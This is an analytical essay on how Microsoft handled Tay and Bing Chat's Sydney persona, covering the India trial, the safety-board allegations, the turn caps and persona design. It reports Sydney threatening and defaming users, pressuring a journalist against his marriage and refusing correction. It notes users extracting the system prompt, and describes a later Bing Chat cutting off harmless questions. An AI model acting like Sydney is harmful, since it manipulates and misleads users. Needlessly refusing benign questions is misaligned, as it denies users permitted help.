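Roulston did not identify the model that people in India were using in late 2022. Microsoft could cite her phrase "earlier models" to argue that Gupta had been talking to a different chatbot, but the phrase is weak evidence because she was describing what the company began testing in late 2020. By late 2022, OpenAI had given Microsoft an early version of GPT-4.

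Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, alleged in a New York Times article of June 2024, reprinted by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, he said. He had heard that Microsoft ran the tests without the approval of the deployment safety board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI that was supposed to review new models for major risks before their public release. He said the board then learned of the tests from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

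If that is right, it is much stronger evidence than the forum thread, because a body responsible for preventing risky releases would have known about the behaviour. But Kokotajlo was partly repeating what others had told him, and the article does not say when the reports reached the board. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* gave the complaint little weight, noting that it was his only specific one in the article and that it rested on what "some employees believed".

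Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed the allegation, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. According to Shaw, Microsoft first released technology built on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

A 2025 book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, contradicts him. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell the company's directors. That winter, Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

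Hagey drew on insiders' accounts, so the book may not be independent of what Kokotajlo had heard. Still, it makes his story more credible. It also fits with Microsoft having the model by the summer of 2022, and with the Associated Press's description of the Indian trial as one of a prototype of the new chatbot. GPT-4 is the more likely model for the trial in late 2022. But Shaw's denial was categorical, and nobody has published a document that would settle the matter.

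Microsoft had a warning either way, but the answer affects how serious it was. If Gupta was using GPT-4, Microsoft had a report of its future product misbehaving. If Gupta was using an unrelated model, then two different models produced much the same hostile character under the same name, which would have been a reason to examine what they had in common, such as Microsoft's instructions or the conversations it used for training.

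Microsoft also said that what it learned from the earlier tests had "helped to inform our work with the new Bing preview", so it can't easily claim that complaints from those tests had no bearing on Bing Chat.

It is unclear whether a full review would have stopped Sydney. Microsoft wrote later that it and OpenAI had established the board's processes in 2021, before any law required them, and had used them for GPT-4. Under the arrangement it describes, a model that reaches certain capability thresholds must be reviewed before its first release. A reviewer looking for dangerous abilities might approve a chatbot that scolds people, since rudeness requires no new ability. Kokotajlo's broader criticism was that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the board, rarely seemed to slow anything down.

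### OpenAI's caution and the pressure to release

According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, OpenAI, which made the model, also cautioned Microsoft in early 2023 against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without training it further. The Journal's unnamed sources said OpenAI had explained that it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre answers.

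OpenAI spent about six months training GPT-4 on people's ratings of its replies before releasing the model under that name in March 2023. Microsoft had launched Bing Chat five weeks before that release, using an earlier version of the model.

The warning was apt, but less specific than it looks in hindsight. "Bizarre" could describe a declaration of love or a recipe with glue in it, and OpenAI had apparently not told Microsoft that the chatbot would threaten people. The sources were anonymous and spoke after the events were public, when people at OpenAI had an interest in being remembered as the cautious partner. Microsoft had the opposite interest. It had at most a few weeks to act between the warning and the launch.

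OpenAI had also added to the hurry. The Journal reported that OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before releasing ChatGPT, while Microsoft was still working on Bing. Some Microsoft executives had misgivings about the timing, and employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from their product. Others at Microsoft saw an advantage in learning from how the public used ChatGPT before releasing their own chatbot.

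Two months later, Microsoft's competitor was Google. Marcus complained that Microsoft's launch had forced Google to abandon its own caution, and Windows Central wrote that both companies were moving too fast in trying to outdo each other. In a New York Times opinion piece quoted by Semafor, the ethics consultant Reid Blackman called for regulation, arguing that nobody should expect companies to make great financial sacrifices for safety unless the law requires them.

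Competition plausibly explains why Microsoft refused to wait, but it explains less about how the company handled the forum thread. Reading complaints from a trial takes little effort and need not delay a launch. A company in a hurry has more reason to read them, since they are the quickest way to find out what is wrong.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Microsoft begins testing a chat feature named Sydney in India |
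| Summer 2022 | OpenAI gives Microsoft an early version of GPT-4 |
| 23 November 2022 | Gupta complains on Microsoft's forum |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 5 December 2022 | A user posts the argument about Twitter's owner |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI reportedly advises Microsoft to slow down |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens the preview of Bing Chat |

### What Tay could have taught

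Scott said on Hard Fork that after Tay, Microsoft "had to go solve all of these problems" to avoid "similar sort of mistakes" (Fortune, 2023). Whether it avoided them depends on what counts as similar. Microsoft learned from Tay that groups of strangers would try to make a chatbot publish racist material. A team that took this seriously would filter hate speech, keep conversations private and hire people to attack the system, and Microsoft did all three for Bing Chat.

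Sydney's behavior was harder to predict from Tay's. Tay did insult individuals, including Zoë Quinn, but mostly because other people wanted it to. In the Twitter argument of December 2022, the user wanted a correct answer but got an accusation. An engineer who knew everything about Tay could have predicted that people would provoke Bing Chat without predicting that it would start an argument with someone who was simply right about a date.

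Tay supports only the claim that something would go wrong, which Scott accepted anyway. Better evidence that Bing Chat would be hostile towards users came in the last weeks before the launch, from the complaints from India and, less precisely, from OpenAI's advice. Microsoft had already received written reports of insults and of a refusal to accept correction, though not of declarations of love. There is no good evidence that the people who decided on the release had read these reports. Kokotajlo's account of the safety board would be such evidence if someone confirmed it.

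Satya Nadella had raised the idea of launching such a system in a more limited setting first and watching it. Microsoft applied this lesson from 2016 directly by launching in India first. When Semafor asked about the trial, a spokesperson said that past lessons had shaped the company's AI principles and that it had put these into practice across its engineering, research and policy teams. However, the person who needed to recognise the name Sydney worked in customer support, outside those teams.

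## Withdrawal: why Tay was shut down and Bing Chat was only limited

The complaint from India did not delay Bing Chat, so Microsoft had to deal with Sydney while people were already using the product. In March 2016 it had switched Tay off within a day. In February 2023 it left Bing Chat on. A company whose chatbot misbehaves has several options:

- full withdrawal, in which nobody can use the chatbot
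- restriction, in which people can still use it, but for shorter conversations or fewer subjects
- correction in service, in which developers change the software while people go on using it

A company can also prepare for trouble by releasing a product to a small number of users first and more later. Microsoft released Bing Chat this way, and when complaints came in, it restricted and corrected the chatbot instead of withdrawing it fully, as it had done with Tay.

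### Tay's shutdown and accidental return

Taking Tay offline stopped new posts. Microsoft also deleted most of the offensive old ones, but this helped less because users had already saved them. In Microsoft's apology of 25 March, Peter Lee, the head of research, said Tay would return only if the company was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. This condition included no test or deadline. Only Microsoft could judge whether it had been met, and the company could leave Tay offline indefinitely without announcing that the project was over.

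Five days later, on 30 March, Tay came back by mistake. It tweeted about drugs and taking a rest, and The Independent's *TayTweets* reported that it also sent a few foul-mouthed tweets. Tay stayed active for about 15 minutes, according to ZDNet's *Microsoft's Tay AI chatbot wakes up, starts tweeting like crazy*. People who unfollowed Tay during that time received a flood of tweets, and some could stop them only by blocking the account.

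These tweets were milder than the previous week's, but they exposed a weakness in the shutdown. The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016) quotes Microsoft's explanation: "As part of testing, she was inadvertently activated on Twitter." The software that engineers were repairing could therefore still post to the account that had caused the scandal. If they had tested it on a separate account with no followers, the same fault would not have bothered anyone.

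### The limits on Bing Chat

Anyone on Twitter could talk to Tay from the first day. Microsoft at first gave only a few thousand people access to Bing Chat, and planned to admit millions by the end of February, according to a New York Times article carried by SupplyChainBrain. In its April 2023 document on the new Bing, Microsoft said that a small preview lets it discover how people use and misuse the product, and deal with problems "before broader release". In practice, it kept admitting people while it worked on the problem.

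Microsoft capped conversations at five turns on Friday 17 February. When a conversation reached the cap, Bing Chat prompted the user to start a new topic, and the model no longer received the earlier text, which therefore could not keep drawing it out of its role. Microsoft gave the same reason for the daily limit of 50 turns, but that limit is harder to explain this way, because ten separate conversations of five turns should confuse the model no more than one does. The daily limit may have been meant to discourage people from probing the chatbot for hours, or to save computing power.

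Microsoft also used its data to argue that few people would notice the limit. It wrote in the announcement that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. A spokesperson gave slightly different figures, saying that 90 per cent of sessions had fewer than 15 messages and less than 1 per cent had 55 or more (Ars Technica, *Microsoft “lobotomized” AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren’t happy*).

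Five turns allow ten messages, five from the user and five from the chatbot. The cap would therefore have cut short the one conversation in ten that had at least 15 messages, which makes it a bigger change than one would expect from the 1 per cent figure.

Microsoft restricted the subjects of conversations as well as their length. Bing Chat now ended a conversation when the user asked something personal, and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reports that this included "How are you?", "What is Bing Chat?" and "Who is Sydney?" Many users were angry about these limits, but restricting subjects addressed a problem that the cap on length could not solve, because Bing Chat had threatened Marvin von Hagen in reply to a single message.

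According to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, a small group met and decided to force conversations to reset and to adjust the system prompt. Before deploying the changes, the team ran a test suite, a fixed set of trials that developers repeat after each change to check whether old faults have returned or new ones have appeared. Test suites work best for known faults, and by mid-February users had published plenty of examples. Neither a reset nor a new system prompt requires retraining the model, which helps explain how Microsoft could act within days.

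Tweets from the time by Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, support the claim about the prompt. Willison (2023), in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, quotes him as writing that the team had "iterated on prompts a lot". A version called v96 would change the chatbot's tone of voice and relax some constraints, and Parakhin called it a prerequisite for allowing more turns.

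Microsoft had begun to loosen the cap by then. In a 21 February post quoted in TipRanks' *Microsoft increasing limits on Bing chat sessions*, the company called the limits a response to "a handful of cases" and promised to bring back longer chats. The limits changed so quickly that Comeau (2023) had to update *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions So The Model Doesn’t Get*, a report on the original cap, within a day.

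| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, announced the ten-turn limit in a tweet, writing that "steady progress with quality of experience" had given the company confidence (reproduced in Digital Trends, *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again*, 2023). As with Lee's condition for Tay, nobody outside Microsoft could check this judgement.

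*Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* (Endicott, 2023) reported the increase to 15 turns a week or so later. This increase is the most informative, because Microsoft had said in February that trouble began in sessions of 15 or more questions. The limit was 20 turns at the end of March, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023), and 30 by June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). From mid-March, then, the cap could no longer be the main thing preventing conversations like Roose's. Either the new prompts, the filters or changes to the model were preventing them, or Microsoft had decided to accept some risk. Microsoft also abolished the waiting list on 4 May.

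### Brad Smith's claim of a fix in 24 hours

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described a much faster repair in a television interview transcribed in CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. When the interviewer suggested that Sydney had no guardrails, Smith replied that it had "jumped the guardrails" after two hours of a kind of prompting Microsoft had not anticipated. He said this was no longer possible by the next evening: "We were able to fix the problem in 24 hours."

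Whether he was right depends partly on when the problem began. The cap of 17 February came:

- one day after The New York Times published Roose's article, on 16 February
- three days after Roose's conversation, on the evening of 14 February
- five days after the quarrel about the *Avatar* film, which Willison dates to 12 February
- 86 days after Deepa Gupta's complaint on Microsoft's forum, on 23 November 2022

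Smith was counting from the two-hour conversation, so his "next evening" was Wednesday 15 February. His figure fits only if counted from the newspaper article. On 15 February, Scott was still telling Roose that Microsoft might experiment with limiting conversation lengths, and O'Brien, the Associated Press reporter, received the message "You're lying to everyone" from Bing Chat. In its review of the first week, published that night, Microsoft wrote only that it might need to add a tool for starting afresh.

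Smith may have been thinking of a change that Microsoft didn't announce. A spokesperson told Bove on 17 February that the company had "updated the service several times in response to user feedback". In an interview excerpted in The Ringer's *Bing chatbot gone wild and why AI could be the story* (2023), Roose also recalled that Microsoft first limited conversations to what he thought was 11 responses, and then to five. But he placed both changes in the days after his article appeared, which is too late to fit Smith's account.

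"Fix" is also too strong a word. CBS News noted that the fix was partly a limit on the number of questions and the length of conversations. This made a two-hour conversation impossible, which was Smith's literal claim, but the model could still produce the same character. In February 2024, Benzinga's *Microsoft's Sydney AI Makes A Comeback?* reported that users had found a similar persona in Copilot, the renamed Bing Chat, and that the persona had called worshipping it a "mandatory requirement".

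That later report is not strong evidence that the original fault remained. By 2024 anyone could read about Sydney, and a user could describe the character to Copilot and ask it to play the part. Microsoft had also changed the product a lot in a year. A more accurate version of Smith's claim is that within about three days of Roose's conversation, Microsoft had made another one like it very unlikely.

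### The case for leaving Bing Chat on

Together, the executives' remarks amount to an argument for keeping Bing Chat running: its replies were unsettling but not unsafe, they affected few users, Microsoft could contain the fault, and it needed people to use the product to improve it.

The judgement that the replies were not unsafe depends on the fact that Bing Chat could only write text. Roose pointed out that it could not act on its messages about wanting to hack computers or spread propaganda. A filter removed its most extreme message, but only after Roose had read it. Smith made light of the emotional side, telling the CBS interviewer "It's a screen, it's not a person" when she remarked that the chatbot had talked like a person and said it had feelings.

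Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told O'Brien that it was "disingenuous" of Microsoft to suggest that Bing Chat's failures were just a matter of tone, since it sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others. A false claim linking a reporter to a murder can damage him even though the chatbot cannot act on it. Roose had trouble sleeping after talking to Bing Chat, even though he knew how language models work. Microsoft's own rules for reviewing sensitive projects treat serious psychological injury as a harm alongside physical injury.

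The best-known conversations of that February left people shaken but not injured, so "unsettling but not unsafe" fairly describes what Microsoft knew had happened. It is much less reliable as a prediction, because most of the people who published their conversations were journalists, researchers and enthusiasts, and Microsoft was about to offer the same chatbot to millions of others, some of whom would be lonely or ill.

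Microsoft's evidence that few users were affected is weaker. Mehdi told NPR that there were "literally a handful of examples" among a million testers, but this compares publicly reported cases with everyone who had access. Most users who were insulted had no reason to tell a newspaper, and NPR's own staff had also had strange experiences with the chatbot. The million probably also included many people who joined after the cap and could never have a long conversation.

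The usage figures don't show how often conversations turned hostile, because they measure only length. The percentages are also less reassuring when converted to numbers of conversations. If a million people each held one conversation without a cap, and 1 per cent of those conversations ran to 50 messages, there would be 10,000 very long conversations. Microsoft could have estimated the rate of hostile conversations from the text it had stored, but it published no such figure.

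There is better evidence that Microsoft could contain the fault. The CBS News interviewer, who tried Bing Chat before and after the changes, complained that it had been "loads of fun" and no longer was, which is roughly what a user would notice if the restrictions had worked. Microsoft also later raised the cap from 5 turns to 30, which it would have had little reason to do if each increase had brought Sydney back.

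If a small team could contain the fault in a few days with resets, filters and a new prompt, it could have done so before the launch. Narayanan noted that OpenAI had done "a decent job" of filtering ChatGPT's toxic replies, and he found it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed those guardrails. Whether Microsoft had removed them or never had them in its version of the model, ChatGPT was already available with better protection. The ease of the repair supports leaving Bing Chat on in late February, but it makes the original release harder to defend.

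Mehdi told NPR that Microsoft did not regret the release, and repeated the argument that public use was needed because a laboratory can't reveal every fault. But by 15 February Microsoft already knew about this fault, and it had Roose's account and its own records. Engineers could have used these to reproduce the conversation and test a repair without giving anyone else access.

Microsoft would eventually have needed real users to confirm that the repair worked, but it didn't need to keep adding more. It could have stopped admitting people from the waiting list for a week, kept the existing testers under a cap, and learned almost as much, which its staged release was designed to allow.

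Together, these premises justify running a restricted Bing Chat after 17 February, but not running it in the days before, when users were publishing its hostile replies and Microsoft had announced no limits. They also don't justify the decision to keep expanding the preview.

### Why Microsoft treated the two chatbots differently

Microsoft may have withdrawn Tay but only limited Bing Chat because Tay posted in public, and because in 2023 the company had better technical controls over Bing Chat and much more money at stake. These explanations are more promising than the need for public use, since Lee had made that argument about Tay too and Microsoft withdrew it anyway.

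Tay tweeted from a Microsoft account, so the company was publishing Holocaust denial while Tay stayed online. Bing Chat's replies stayed private unless a user shared them. This difference alone could justify withdrawing Tay at once but taking a few days to act on Bing Chat.

Better controls made it realistic to limit Bing Chat rather than shut it down. Microsoft could shorten conversations, rewrite the prompt or block a subject while people were using it. Tay may have been harder to correct. After several days of repairs, it still got stuck in a loop as soon as it was live. Even so, Microsoft could have disabled the command to repeat users' words, if that command was built in, or made the account private and let a few hundred approved people talk to Tay. It stopped the experiment instead, which suggests that it saw little reason to save it.

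Money seems to explain why Microsoft shut down Tay but only limited Bing Chat. On the day Tay appeared, Fortune (2016) described chatbots like it as research projects that might never become products worth selling. Shutting Tay down caused Microsoft some embarrassment but lost it very little revenue. Bing Chat was central to Microsoft's attempt to win users from Google, and Bove noted that even small gains in search could bring in billions of dollars in advertising. On launch day, Microsoft told advertisers that conversations would help it better understand what users wanted. Reuters reported on 17 February, the day Microsoft capped conversations, that the company was planning how to put ads into the chatbot's results.

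Narayanan told NPR that a company that tries to anticipate every kind of interaction may take so long that a competitor undercuts it, and that where to draw the line is "very unclear". He still thought that Microsoft had drawn it in the wrong place and that the release had not been responsible. Smith defended the timing of the release to CBS News partly by saying that the United States was in a race with China.

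Zo, the chatbot that replaced Tay, helps separate these explanations. It was a minor product with older technology, and it first talked to users on a private messaging app. Microsoft kept it running after it called the Qur'an very violent in 2017, and it stayed available until 2019. Large commercial stakes can't explain that decision. The private setting is a better explanation, but Zo's known lapses were also fewer and milder than Tay's, so the comparison doesn't show how much privacy mattered.

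The public setting and the content of Tay's posts therefore probably account for most of the difference between a shutdown and a restriction. It is hard to imagine Microsoft leaving Bing Chat on for ten days if it had been posting racist slogans to a public account every few seconds, whatever the advertising was worth. The commercial stakes better explain why Microsoft did not take the easier precaution of closing the waiting list for a week. A pause would have protected new users and required almost no technical work, but Microsoft would have had to admit, days after presenting Bing as the future of search, that the product was not ready for more people.

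## Persona expressiveness: whether the concern was new in 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft limited the length of Bing Chat's conversations and stopped the chatbot from talking about itself. Many users found the result dull. In 2016 the company had apologised for what Tay posted, but not for Tay's personality, which it had advertised. Sydney showed that a chatbot can cause trouble by being too expressive, that is, by displaying too much emotion, opinion and sense of self. Whether this lesson was new to Microsoft depends on which part of Sydney's behaviour one means.

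### Five problems behind the word "tone"

Suppose a chatbot wrongly insists that it is still 2022, and a user corrects it. Its reply could go wrong in several ways:

- offensive content, such as "People from your country never could count", which demeans people however calmly the chatbot puts it
- tone, such as "As I have already explained, it is 2022", which is condescending although it insults nobody
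- displayed emotion, such as "I'm so upset that you keep saying this", which expresses a feeling whether or not the program has one
- a claim to an inner life, such as "I have feelings, and I want to be free", which asserts that the program has experiences or wishes
- emotional pressure, such as "If you cared about me, you would apologise", which uses feelings to push the user into doing something

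These problems often occur together, but any of them can occur alone. A cartoon mouse can display emotion and claim to long for cheese without harming anyone. A chatbot can also pressure someone without mentioning feelings of its own, as Sydney did in November 2022 when it told Deepa Gupta that nobody would listen to a complaint.

The two problems also hurt different people. Offensive content can hurt anyone who reads it, including people who have never used the chatbot, while emotional pressure mostly hurts the user and probably works best on users who like the chatbot.

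| Problem | Tay | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive content | Holocaust denial and praise of Hitler | Comparing a reporter to Hitler |
| Tone | Slang and jokes about marijuana | Scolding a user who had given the right year |
| Displayed emotion | A long row of smiles while asking users to teach it | An angry red-faced emoji |
| Claim to an inner life | A favourite food | A wish to be alive |
| Emotional pressure | No well-known example | Telling Roose that he and his spouse did not love each other |

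Santa Clara University's *Tay and Xiaoice have much to tell us* reproduces the message containing Tay's smiles. The angry emoji comes from Bing Chat's long argument with an Associated Press reporter, which alone includes most of the items on the list. The chatbot mocked the reporter's height, face and teeth, wrote that it no longer trusted him, and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods about it.

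The lack of an example of Tay putting emotional pressure on a user is weak evidence that it never did. Most people exchanged only short public messages with it, and it was online for only 16 hours, so they had little time to become attached. Tay might also have pressured someone in a private chat that nobody published.

### Tay's personality as an attraction

Microsoft's official description of Tay was "A.I fam from the internet that's got zero chill", as quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft's Tay is an AI chat bot with 'zero chill'* (2016). "Zero chill" is slang for being unable to stay calm or hold back. The line was a joke for young Americans, but Microsoft was still offering a lack of restraint as a reason to talk to its chatbot.

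Microsoft gave Tay some personal details. The name reportedly stood for "thinking about you", and CNN (2016) reported that its favourite food was "bite sized cookies all day err day yo!" Taken literally, this is a claim to an inner life, and so is Tay's remark about its "parents" in a Microsoft laboratory. But Tay's description began with the letters "A.I", and a spokeswoman told CNN that Tay was just for entertainment, so few users would have taken the cookie claim seriously. In February 2023, by contrast, some early users of Bing Chat posted screenshots in which it claimed to be human.

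Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote about personality only as a strength in the company's apology for Tay. He praised XiaoIce, its Chinese chatbot, for "delighting with its stories and conversations", and blamed Tay's failure on an attack. He also promised to apply lessons from China and Japan, but didn't explain what they were.

Microsoft could have learned how attached people become to a chatbot from XiaoIce, which it ran in China. Users often told XiaoIce that they loved it. A scientist told The New York Times that her friends had used it to make their parents think they were in a relationship. One of XiaoIce's messages read, "It's not what you talk about that's important, but who you talk with." Reports like these appeared in 2015, and Microsoft regarded XiaoIce as a success.

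In 2016, Microsoft kept this kind of chatbot separate from its practical assistant. According to Vanian, Lee told a conference earlier in March 2016 that the company was not ready to use XiaoIce's techniques in Cortana, its voice assistant. He may have meant only that the technology was immature. Still, Microsoft offered banter through Tay and practical help through Cortana in 2016, whereas Bing Chat offered both in 2023.

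### Whether Microsoft missed a lesson

Personality was central to Sydney's worst replies but incidental to most of Tay's worst posts. Even if Tay had written in a flat, impersonal style, users could still have told it to repeat racist slogans, and it would have posted them. In that style, Bing Chat would have made no declarations of love, and the quarrel about *Avatar* would have been an ordinary factual error.

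This comparison leaves out the possibility that Tay's personality attracted the abuse. *Tay: Crowdsourcing a PR Nightmare*, an essay on a Harvard website, contrasts Tay's users with the contributors to Weathernews, a weather service, who may have behaved better because they shared a purpose. It suggests that a different persona and a serious aim, such as advancing AI research, might have drawn a smaller but more productive crowd to Tay.

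The essay's claim is plausible, since a joking teenager is a more tempting target than a research questionnaire. But trolls also attack dull targets if enough people are watching, and Microsoft wanted a large audience. Even if the essay is right and Tay showed that a persona can provoke users into abusing a chatbot, Microsoft would still have had to work out for itself that a chatbot might abuse or court its users.

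Tay therefore gave Microsoft little reason to worry about emotional behaviour, but XiaoIce gave it more. Santa Clara University quotes Ars Technica's suggestion that Chinese censorship may have protected XiaoIce from the kind of abuse Tay received. Censorship might explain why nobody taught XiaoIce hateful slogans, but not why people told it that they loved it. Microsoft had little reason to assume that only users in China would form such attachments.

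The worry was also familiar elsewhere in the industry. In the years after Amazon released its voice assistant Alexa, many leaders in AI grew more reluctant to make their systems seem human, according to the Associated Press. In June 2022, eight months before Sydney became famous, Google engineer Blake Lemoine made international news by saying he believed the company's chatbot LaMDA, which claimed to have an inner life, was sentient.

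The Bing team seems to have given persona expressiveness a low priority. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, tweeted that the attacks on Sydney were a "genuine surprise" and that the team had been focusing on accuracy, responsible AI and security. Responsible AI could have covered emotional behaviour, but Microsoft's published examples of harmful content did not include a chatbot making romantic advances to its user.

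Microsoft did miss a lesson, then, but it came more from XiaoIce than from Tay. Although reports described users declaring their love to XiaoIce, that would not have fully prepared the company for Sydney, which in 2023 declared its love to a user unprompted and argued with him when he turned it down.

### Where Sydney's manner came from

Bing Chat's manner could have come from its system prompt, from the name Sydney or from the way its developers trained the model. The evidence about the prompt is the most direct, because users extracted the prompt and Microsoft confirmed that its rules were genuine. Warren's article for The Verge, *These are Microsoft’s Bing AI secret rules*, lists nearly 40 of them.

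Most of Microsoft's rules for the model concern searching, formatting and suggestions for the user's next message. One calls for replies that are "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging". The rules neither require nor forbid expressions of anger or affection. The only rule that mentions emotional harm is about users who request harmful content, and no rule covers the model itself hurting a user.

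Two of the rules may have encouraged hostility. One required the model to refuse to reveal or change its rules because they were "confidential and permanent", and the other required its reasoning to be "defensible". A language model playing someone with a secret to guard and a position to defend may well produce a suspicious, stubborn character, like the one that threatened Marvin von Hagen. This is a guess, because nobody has published a comparison of the same model with and without those rules.

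The printed rules were probably not the whole prompt. Parakhin indicated in a tweet that the real prompt would also contain sample exchanges, which show a model how to reply. A few chatty samples could influence the model's manner more than a list of adjectives.

Bing Chat's description of its instructions cannot reliably replace the part that did not leak. It described Sydney to the Associated Press as wanting to be "informative, visual, logical and actionable" and to "not pretend to be a person or a friend". The adjectives are in the printed rules, but none of those rules mentions pretending to be a person or a friend. Either Microsoft had put this in a part that did not leak, or the model made it up.

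The name is a less likely cause, because the chatbot was called Sydney for about two years while it was still fairly bland. Some Bing users had been talking to it since late 2020. In *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years*, Warren reported that, according to people familiar with the early work, it had "far less personality" until late 2022. The personality appeared after OpenAI gave Microsoft a new model in the summer of 2022, and Gupta's complaint from India came that autumn.

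The name may still have made the problem worse. Most of the leaked rules begin with the word "Sydney", but they also require the model to introduce itself as Bing and keep the name Sydney secret. This gave the model a hidden identity, which it revealed in its conversation with Roose when it declared its love. Microsoft told Warren that it was phasing out the name, but that the name might still appear occasionally.

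Training probably had the largest effect. ChatGPT also used OpenAI's technology, but it was far less likely to insult people and usually declined or dodged provocative questions. OpenAI had trained it extensively on people's ratings of its replies. Some outside observers inferred that Microsoft, in its hurry, had trained its own version mostly on sample dialogues, with little or no training on ratings. OpenAI reportedly warned that the model needed more training, which fits this theory, but Microsoft has never published a full account of how it trained the February model.

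Some of Sydney's personality was apparently deliberate. After leaving for the e-commerce company Shopify, Parakhin gave an interview to the podcast Latent Space. According to the show notes, he explains why Sydney's personality "was not an accident" and what he learned from "deliberately shaping AI character early on". This is consistent with the rule about entertaining replies. But designing a lively character is very different from designing one that threatens people, so his account does not show that the threats were deliberate.

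### "A style we didn't intend"

In its review of Bing Chat's first week, Microsoft said the chatbot's mirroring had resulted in "a style we didn't intend". The company also welcomed "social entertainment" in that review, so it evidently wanted some of the personality without all of its effects.

"Style" fairly describes scolding someone about the date, and perhaps an angry emoji, but not a false claim that a reporter was involved in a murder, which would be just as false and nearly as damaging in a friendly style. It also doesn't describe the attempt to turn Roose against his marriage, which Sydney could have made in gentle, polite language.

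Arvind Narayanan was therefore right to object to Microsoft's talk of tone. He told the Associated Press that problems such as defamation were "far more serious issues than the tone being off", and a change of tone would not fix them.

Tone still matters, partly because it affects whether people believe a mistake. Parakhin acknowledged in a tweet that the model should not sound so confident when it might be wrong. If Bing Chat had answered that it thought the year was 2022 but could be mistaken, the user could easily have corrected it.

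Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, responded mainly to Sydney's claims to an inner life. When a CBS News interviewer called Sydney chilling, he attributed the reaction partly to "a lifetime of science fiction". She asked whether he had killed Sydney, and he joked that he did not think "she was ever alive". That answers people who believe the program has feelings, but the conversation kept Roose awake even though he did not believe this.

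### Silence about feelings and a choice of tones

Microsoft responded to Sydney's claims about itself by making Bing Chat refuse to discuss them. Warren found that by late February, when a user asked how it was feeling, it replied, "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation". Gizmodo also found that it cut short discussions of its feelings, and it had ended another exchange with "This conversation is over. Goodbye." A later version of the system prompt reportedly told the model to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience, and to end the conversation if it disagreed with the user.

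These rules would prevent most claims to an inner life, and ending disagreements would prevent long quarrels. But they also blocked harmless remarks, as Zo's refusal to discuss the Middle East had. Refusing this way was not neutral, since a chatbot that writes "I prefer" is expressing a preference, and ending the conversation when someone asks "How are you?" is ruder than answering.

A short factual reply would have worked better, such as "I'm a computer program, so I don't have good or bad days. What would you like to look up?" Microsoft may not have trusted the model to stick to that answer if the user asked again. Roose's conversation, after all, had started with ordinary questions and answers.

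Microsoft also responded by letting users choose how the chatbot wrote. On 15 February it was considering a toggle between precision and creativity. Six days later, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* presented the idea as a choice of tone. Precise would give short answers focused on search, Creative would give "longer and more chatty" ones, and Balanced would fall in between. When Microsoft introduced the settings soon afterwards, it described Creative answers as longer and more descriptive, and gave each setting its own colour.

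Parakhin had explained in a tweet that the team could make Bing very interesting and creative, or very grounded in facts, but that it was "super-hard to get both". He later wrote that the settings used different prompts and differently trained models. Users were therefore choosing between several versions of the chatbot, not just adjusting its style.

Each setting combined a manner with a kind of answer, though a user might want to choose them separately. Someone who chose Creative to write a poem also got the chattier manner, and no setting offered precise facts from a warm, friendly assistant. Microsoft offered no separate control for displayed emotion or for claims to an inner life.

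Choosing a chatty assistant does not mean agreeing to be threatened. Microsoft appears to have recognised this, because it did not let users choose whether the chatbot was hostile. In the same release notes, Microsoft wrote that it had changed behaviour that made replies appear "defensive or adversarial", and that replies should now be more engaging. It was trying to make the chatbot both livelier and less hostile, which makes sense only if a chatbot can be lively without being hostile.

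### The users who wanted Sydney back

Some users liked Sydney and were sorry to lose it. A Laptop Mag writer had hoped since childhood for a robot best friend like the one in the film *The Iron Giant*, and was delighted when Bing Chat developed a second personality (*Bing AI was the friend I always wanted*). In UnHerd, another writer described reading Roose's conversation with Sydney and fantasising about comforting it, while thinking this response foolish and gullible. Stratechery's analyst had written about Bing's factual errors, but decided a day later that the focus on facts was "missing the point".

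Three writers are poor evidence of how common such feelings were, because they had a professional reason to describe an unusual reaction. Parakhin's informal Twitter poll is not much better. In it, 94 per cent of respondents wanted limits higher than six turns per session, but only 64 people answered, and people who follow a Bing executive are unlikely to be typical users.

In 2016 some Twitter users also defended Tay, campaigning under the hashtag #JusticeForTay against what they took to be Microsoft's editing of its posts. Some of them may only have wanted the abuse to continue, but by 2023 Microsoft had already seen people object when it appeared to tone down a chatbot.

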